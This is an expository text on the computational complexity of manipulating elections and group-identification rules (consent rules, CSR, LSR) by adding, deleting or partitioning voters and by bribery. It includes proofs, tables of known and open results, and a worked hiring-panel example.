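| Approval | Adding or deleting voters, constructive | Proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates |
| Plurality | Deleting candidates, constructive | The number of candidates |
| Plurality | Adding candidates, either goal | None |
| Plurality | Deleting candidates, destructive | None |
| Condorcet | Adding or deleting voters, constructive | None |
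| All three | Every resistant form of partitioning | None |

"None" means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. For approval voting, no such algorithm can improve on the logarithmic factor by more than a constant factor unless P = NP. The guarantee for plurality voting has little practical value, because the algorithm deletes every rival.

Partitioning has no approximate solution, because an algorithm that always found some successful split would also decide whether one existed, which is already NP-hard. The attacker therefore cannot avoid the NP-hard problem by accepting a less efficient attack.

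These results suggest that resistance is stronger in some cases than in others. Condorcet voting and approval voting are both resistant to an attacker who adds voters to make a candidate win, but only approval voting has a fast method for finding an attack that adds close to the fewest voters needed, with a guaranteed limit on the excess. Bui and colleagues measure the worst case, so a problem with no guaranteed approximation may still be easy on most real elections.

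### The case for resistance

The best argument for resistance is that useful rules can be resistant to many more types of attack than they can be immune to. Hemaspaandra and colleagues describe resistance as "less trivializable than immunity", since even a rule that elects nobody is immune to every standard attack. They proved that a rule can be resistant to all twenty standard types of control while its winners remain easy to compute.

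The method combines several rules into a hybrid. Each candidate has a number as a name, and the hybrid chooses a rule by the remainders when these numbers are divided by three. If every remainder is 0, it uses plurality voting. If every remainder is 1, it uses Condorcet voting. Otherwise, it uses a third rule, which elects a candidate whom a majority ranks first, unless each of the other candidates appears in exactly one voter's top four.

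The third rule is artificial, but unlike the other two, it is resistant to destructive attacks on the voters. Suppose that every voter ranks d first and then the three members of some triple. An attacker who deletes voters to stop d from winning has to leave voters whose triples together contain every other candidate exactly once, which is the exact cover problem.

The hybrid is resistant to an attack if any one of its three rules is. Multiplying every candidate's number by three turns a hard instance for plurality voting into one for the hybrid. Every number then leaves remainder 0 when divided by three, so the hybrid uses plurality voting whatever candidates or voters the attacker adds, deletes or partitions. A fast method for attacking the hybrid would therefore solve the hard problem for plurality voting. The same argument works for the other two rules if 1 or 2 is added to the new numbers.

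Immunities don't combine so easily. Suppose one rule elects the only voter's first choice, another elects the only voter's last choice, and neither elects anyone if there is more than one voter. Both are immune to constructive control by adding candidates. Suppose a hybrid uses the first rule if all the candidates' numbers are even and the second otherwise. If the only candidates are 2 and 4 and the voter prefers 2, then 2 wins. An attacker can make 4 win by adding candidate 1, whom the voter ranks above 4, because the hybrid then switches to the second rule.

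A referee objected that most sets of candidates would have mixed remainders, so the last rule would decide nearly every election. Hemaspaandra and colleagues replied that they did not mean the hybrid for real elections. They wanted to rule out a possible impossibility theorem, and the hybrid does so by showing that a rule with easily computed winners can be resistant to all twenty attacks.

They also showed that the hybrid keeps many hard instances if one of its rules has them, but conceded that these could be a tiny share of all instances. If 2^50 of the 2^100 instances of some length are hard, there are about a quadrillion hard instances, but a randomly chosen instance has about one chance in a quadrillion of being hard. The hybrid therefore shows that broad resistance is possible, but not that typical elections would be protected. It also treats candidates differently according to their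 names, which few voters would accept.

### Choosing a rule for a known threat

Suppose a department of thirty chooses a hiring panel from its own members. The dean wants to keep two particular colleagues off the panel and can send up to three people elsewhere on the day of the vote. Both colleagues qualify themselves. The department is considering f^(1,5) and f^(5,1).

Under f^(1,5), the dean cannot succeed, because the rule is immune to destructive control by deletion. The drawback is that everyone who wants to be on the panel gets a place. Under f^(5,1), members need support from at least four others, and the dean's problem is NP-complete in general. But the dean only has to check the 3,683 sets of up to three people from the 28 who are not targets, so the hardness result offers no practical protection.

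The two colleagues' supporters give them some protection. Under f^(5,1), excluding a member with p supporters takes at least p − 4 deletions, so the dean cannot exclude anyone with eight or more supporters. If both colleagues have exactly seven supporters, the dean succeeds only if at least three people outside the pair qualify both of them. This protection depends on the profile and the budget but, like immunity, not on the dean's computing power.

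The comparison changes if the dean has other powers:

| What the dean can do | f^(1,5) | f^(5,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Send three people away | Immune | Members with eight or more supporters are safe |
| Add three people | Members who qualify themselves are safe | Immune |
| Split the department for a first round | Immune | The dean can exclude any two members |

Splitting the department is the most serious threat to f^(5,1). The dean can put the two colleagues in a part by themselves, where each needs five supporters but has at most two, however many of the other 28 people support them. Destructive control by partitioning is NP-complete under this rule, but this attack requires no search.

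If the department wants colleagues to be able to reject unsuitable volunteers, and suitable members usually have at least eight supporters, f^(5,1) is a reasonable choice against a dean who can send away at most three people. The department should also require a single vote of all its members, because neither broad support nor NP-completeness would protect the two colleagues from a split.

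## Attacks whose complexity is unknown

A question mark in Junker's tables means that nobody had shown whether the attack problem is solvable in polynomial time or NP-hard. In most of these cases, a small example shows that the attack sometimes succeeds, so the rule is known to be susceptible, but not how hard it is to find a successful attack. Constructive bribery with t = 2 was open in 2017, but there was a hardness proof by 2020.

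The table lists the main open problems and the latest date at which a paper is known to have listed each one as open. Some may have been solved since. The results in the last column go beyond those papers and are proved or explained below.

| Problem | Listed as open | What can be added |
|---|---|---|
| CSR, destructive partitioning | March 2022 | Easy for one target |
| CSR, constructive partitioning | March 2022 | NP-complete |
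| CSR, exact or mixed partitioning | March 2022 | Immune under Junker's convention |
| f^(s,1) with s ≥ 2, emptying the group by partitioning | March 2022 | NP-complete for s = 2 |
| Consent rules, microbribery with r approvals each | March 2026 | Polynomial for constant r, s and t |
| LSR, the same with r = 2 | March 2022 | NP-complete |
| CSR, the same with r = 3 | March 2026 | NP-complete |
| CSR, the same with r = 2 | March 2022 | Nothing |

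### Excluding people by partitioning under CSR

A three-person example shows that CSR is susceptible to destructive partitioning. Suppose that c qualifies c and a, while a and d qualify only c. Then c is the only starter, and the group is {a, c}. If the attacker puts c in one part and a and d in the other, nobody in the second part qualifies a or d, so both are eliminated. Only c reaches the final round, and the group becomes {c}.

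Constructive partitioning can succeed too. Suppose a qualifies only a, and b qualifies nobody. Together they have no starter, so the group is empty. If the attacker separates them, everyone in a's part qualifies a, so a survives. b drops out, and the final group is {a}.

Erdélyi and colleagues solved the destructive problem for mutual opinions, where a qualifies b exactly when b qualifies a. This might happen if people form coalitions, or if they qualify anyone similar enough to themselves. In outline, their algorithm works as follows:

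1. If a target is a starter, the attack is impossible, because that person is a starter in any part.
2. Otherwise, put all the starters in one part, W, and reserve the other part, U, for the targets. Every target qualifies every starter, so every starter qualifies every target and would carry them through both rounds.
3. Look for an unassigned person whom everyone outside W qualifies. This person would be a starter in U and would carry the targets through, so move them to W. Repeat until there is no such person.
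4. Put everyone else in U. The attack succeeds if U has no starter.

The algorithm takes time proportional to n³, but it can be simplified. When opinions are mutual, a starter qualifies everyone, since everyone qualifies the starter. So if everyone outside W qualifies a person, the whole society does, and that person is already in W. Step 3 therefore never moves anyone, and U never contains a starter. The attack succeeds exactly when no target is a starter, and the attacker only has to separate the starters from everyone else.

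If opinions are not mutual, separating the targets from the starters can be a mistake. Suppose that c qualifies c and y, y qualifies c and x, and x qualifies everyone. CSR starts with c, then admits y, then x. The attacker wants x out:

- If c and y are together and x is alone, all three survive, and y brings x in again in the final round.
- If x and y are together and c is alone, x is a starter in their part and brings y through. All three survive, so the final round repeats the original decision.
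- If c and x are together and y is alone, x drops out because c is the only starter in that part and does not qualify x. y drops out too, so the group is {c}.

The successful split puts the target with the starter. A similar split works against any single target who is not a starter. If the target disqualifies themselves, the attacker puts them alone in one part; otherwise, the attacker puts them in a part with one person who disqualifies them. In either case, the target is not a starter in that part and nobody else there qualifies them, so they drop out. With one target, the attack therefore succeeds exactly when at least one person disqualifies that target.

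Several targets can get in the way of one another. In this society, the attacker wants both x and y out:

| | about c | about p | about q | about x | about y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker can exclude x by pairing x with p, or y by pairing y with q, but cannot exclude both. To exclude both, the attacker would have to put x and y in the part without c, since c is a starter in any part and qualifies both targets. If p is missing from that part, everyone there qualifies x. If q is missing, everyone there qualifies y. If p and q are both there, both are starters, and p qualifies y. At least one target therefore survives any split, and c then admits that target in the final round. The complexity of finding a split that excludes several targets, or of determining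 that none exists, is unknown.

The separator method for deletion does not settle this question, because a person whom the attacker moves to the other part may survive there and restore a chain in the final round, while a deleted person cannot return. In the three-person example, putting c alone in one part cuts the chain from c to x for only one round.

The hardness proofs for consent rules do not carry over directly either. In Yang and Dimitrov's 3-satisfiability construction, everyone disqualifies themselves, so under CSR no part would have a starter, and the group would be empty whatever the attacker did.

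### Getting people in by partitioning under CSR

Partitioning can add someone to the group under CSR only if the group is empty before the split. Otherwise there is a starter c, whom everyone qualifies, so c survives the first round and is a starter again in the final. Since c qualifies any other starter in the final, a chain of qualifications connects c to everyone in the final group. That chain existed before the split, so everyone on it was already in the group.

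Finding a split that brings people in is NP-complete. The proof again uses the problem of dividing items into two classes so that no listed triple lies within one. The construction has two leaders, u and w, a hub h, and two blockers, d and e. It also has a person for each item and two witnesses for each triple, one for u and one for w. The opinions are:

| Person | Who qualifies them |
|---|---|
| u | Everyone except e and the witnesses for w |
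| w | Everyone except d and the witnesses for u |
| h | Everyone except d and e |
| Each item | u and w |
| Each witness | The three items in their triple |
| d | d and e |
| e | d and e |

Nobody has everyone's approval, so the group is empty. The targets are everyone except d and e.

Suppose the items can be divided as required. The attacker puts u, d, h, the witnesses for u and one class of items in one part, and everyone else in the other. In the first part, u is a starter and brings in h and the items. Those items bring in the witnesses, because every triple has an item in each class. The same happens in w's part. Nobody brings in d or e, so both drop out. In the final round, everyone approves of h, who brings in u and w. They bring in the items, and the items bring in the witnesses, so the attack succeeds.

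Conversely, suppose that some split gets all the targets in. They must all reach the final round, and h is the only person they all qualify, so h must be the starter there. Therefore d and e must both have dropped out earlier. Neither was in a part without targets, because d and e qualify themselves and each other and would have survived there.

The part containing d therefore has a surviving target, so it has a starter. No target qualifies d or e, and the only other person whom d qualifies is u, so the starter is u. Everyone in that part must qualify u, so e and all the witnesses for w are in the other part. By the same reasoning, the starter there is w, and all the witnesses for u are in the part with u. Each witness survives only if an item from their triple is in the same part. Every triple thus has an item in each part, which gives the required division.

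Under Junker's convention, the first fact about CSR also makes it immune to attacks with exact or mixed goals. A mixed goal requires excluding a current member, so the group already has a starter and nobody new can get in. The same applies to an exact goal that includes some people and excludes others. Emptying the group is impossible because the starter always stays, and getting everyone in is impossible because the final round would repeat the original decision.

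This immunity depends on the convention. If the convention only required at least one person the attacker wants selected to be initially unselected, exact partitioning would be NP-complete, because a successful split in the construction above selects exactly the targets.

### Emptying the group under f^(s,1)

When t = 1 and s is at least 2, partitioning under a consent rule cannot add anyone to the group, but it can sometimes remove everyone from it. Under f^(2,1), two people who qualify themselves and each other are both in the group. If the attacker separates them, each has only their own support, and both drop out. For larger s, s people who all qualify themselves and one another are all in the group, and splitting them into two nonempty parts removes them all.

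Junker's hardness proof for exact partitioning does not cover these rules because it adapts a construction in which the attacker must add people, which requires t ≥ 2. The case s = 2 is NP-complete by the construction used earlier for destructive partitioning, but the complexity for s ≥ 3 is unknown.

For any s ≥ 2, a society is easy to empty if opinions about others are mutual and nobody has more than 2s − 3 supporters besides themselves. The attacker starts with any split and repeatedly moves anyone who has more than half of those supporters in their own part to the other part. Each move reduces the number of pairs within a part who qualify each other, so the process must stop. Everyone then has at most s − 2 supporters in their part besides themselves. Even with their own approval they have at most s − 1, so everyone drops out in the first round. Under f^(3,1), for example, the attack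 always succeeds if opinions about others are mutual and everyone has at most three supporters besides themselves.

### When everyone must qualify exactly r people

Erdélyi and Yang also studied microbribery when everyone must qualify exactly r people, before and after the attack. A briber who buys a new approval must then have the same person withdraw another, so the changes come in pairs. For constructive goals, the published results are:

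| Rule | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r ≥ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rules | Polynomial if s = 1 or t = 1, otherwise open | Open | Open | Open |
| LSR | Polynomial | Open | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| CSR | Polynomial | Open | Open | NP-complete |

The limit can make a goal impossible. Suppose that three people each qualify only themselves, that r = 1, and that the briber wants f^(2,1) to select two of them. Each target needs two approvals, so the briber needs four, but three people can give only three. Without the limit, the briber could pay each target to qualify the other as well.

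Under consent rules, the limit also stops the briber from dealing with each target separately, because an approval for one may have to come at another's expense. The problem is nevertheless solvable in polynomial time when r, s and t are constants:

1. A target who disqualifies themselves needs at least n − t + 1 supporters to get in.
2. Everyone together gives rn approvals. If n is greater than (r + 1)(t − 1), this is too few for r + 1 people to have n − t + 1 supporters each. At most r targets can therefore get in while disqualifying themselves. Smaller societies have a constant maximum size, so an algorithm can try every profile.
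3. In a larger society, try every set of at most r targets as the ones who disqualify themselves. There are at most about n^r such sets.
4. For each set, find the cheapest way for everyone to give exactly r approvals and for every target to receive enough. An existing approval costs nothing and a new one costs one. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. The number of changed opinions is twice the cost.

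Junker describes a similar use of flows for predicting who could be in the group when some opinions are unknown. The argument here covers r = 1 when both quotas are at least 2, but not when the quotas grow with the size of the society.

For LSR, Erdélyi and Yang's hardness proof for r = 3 represents each triple in an exact cover problem by a person who gives all three approvals to the targets in that triple. The group initially consists of people who qualify themselves and have spare approvals. These people must bring in 3m targets with m new approvals.

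The same idea works with r = 2 if the person for each triple qualifies one of its targets and a helper, and the helper qualifies the other two targets. Each original member qualifies themselves and one other member, and the targets qualify only original members. A new approval can lead to at most three targets through existing approvals, so m new approvals are enough only if the chosen triples form an exact cover. An exact cover is also sufficient, because m members can each redirect their approval of another member to the person for a chosen triple.

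Under CSR, everyone must also qualify the starter, so the corresponding construction uses r = 3. The original members can form a chain from the starter, each qualifying the next two people in it. Each of the first m members can then redirect their approval of the person two places ahead without breaking the chain. The people representing the triples and their helpers qualify no original member except the starter, so m new approvals are too few to create another starter.

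When r = 2 under CSR, this construction no longer works. Each person has one approval left after qualifying the starter, so the group is a single chain, and the briber has to build one that includes every target. This resembles the Hamiltonian path problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once. Junker reports that the prediction problem with unknown opinions is NP-complete under CSR for r ≥ 2, by a reduction from Hamiltonian path. This result does not settle the bribery problem, where the briber starts from a complete profile and has a budget.

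The limit on approvals makes control harder to define, because someone who qualifies a person not taking part gives fewer than r approvals to participants. Junker suggests that people could rank everyone and qualify the r participants they rank highest. If the group is split, each part would then need at least r people, and moving someone to the other part could change whom the others qualify. The complexity of control attacks may therefore depend on which definition is used.
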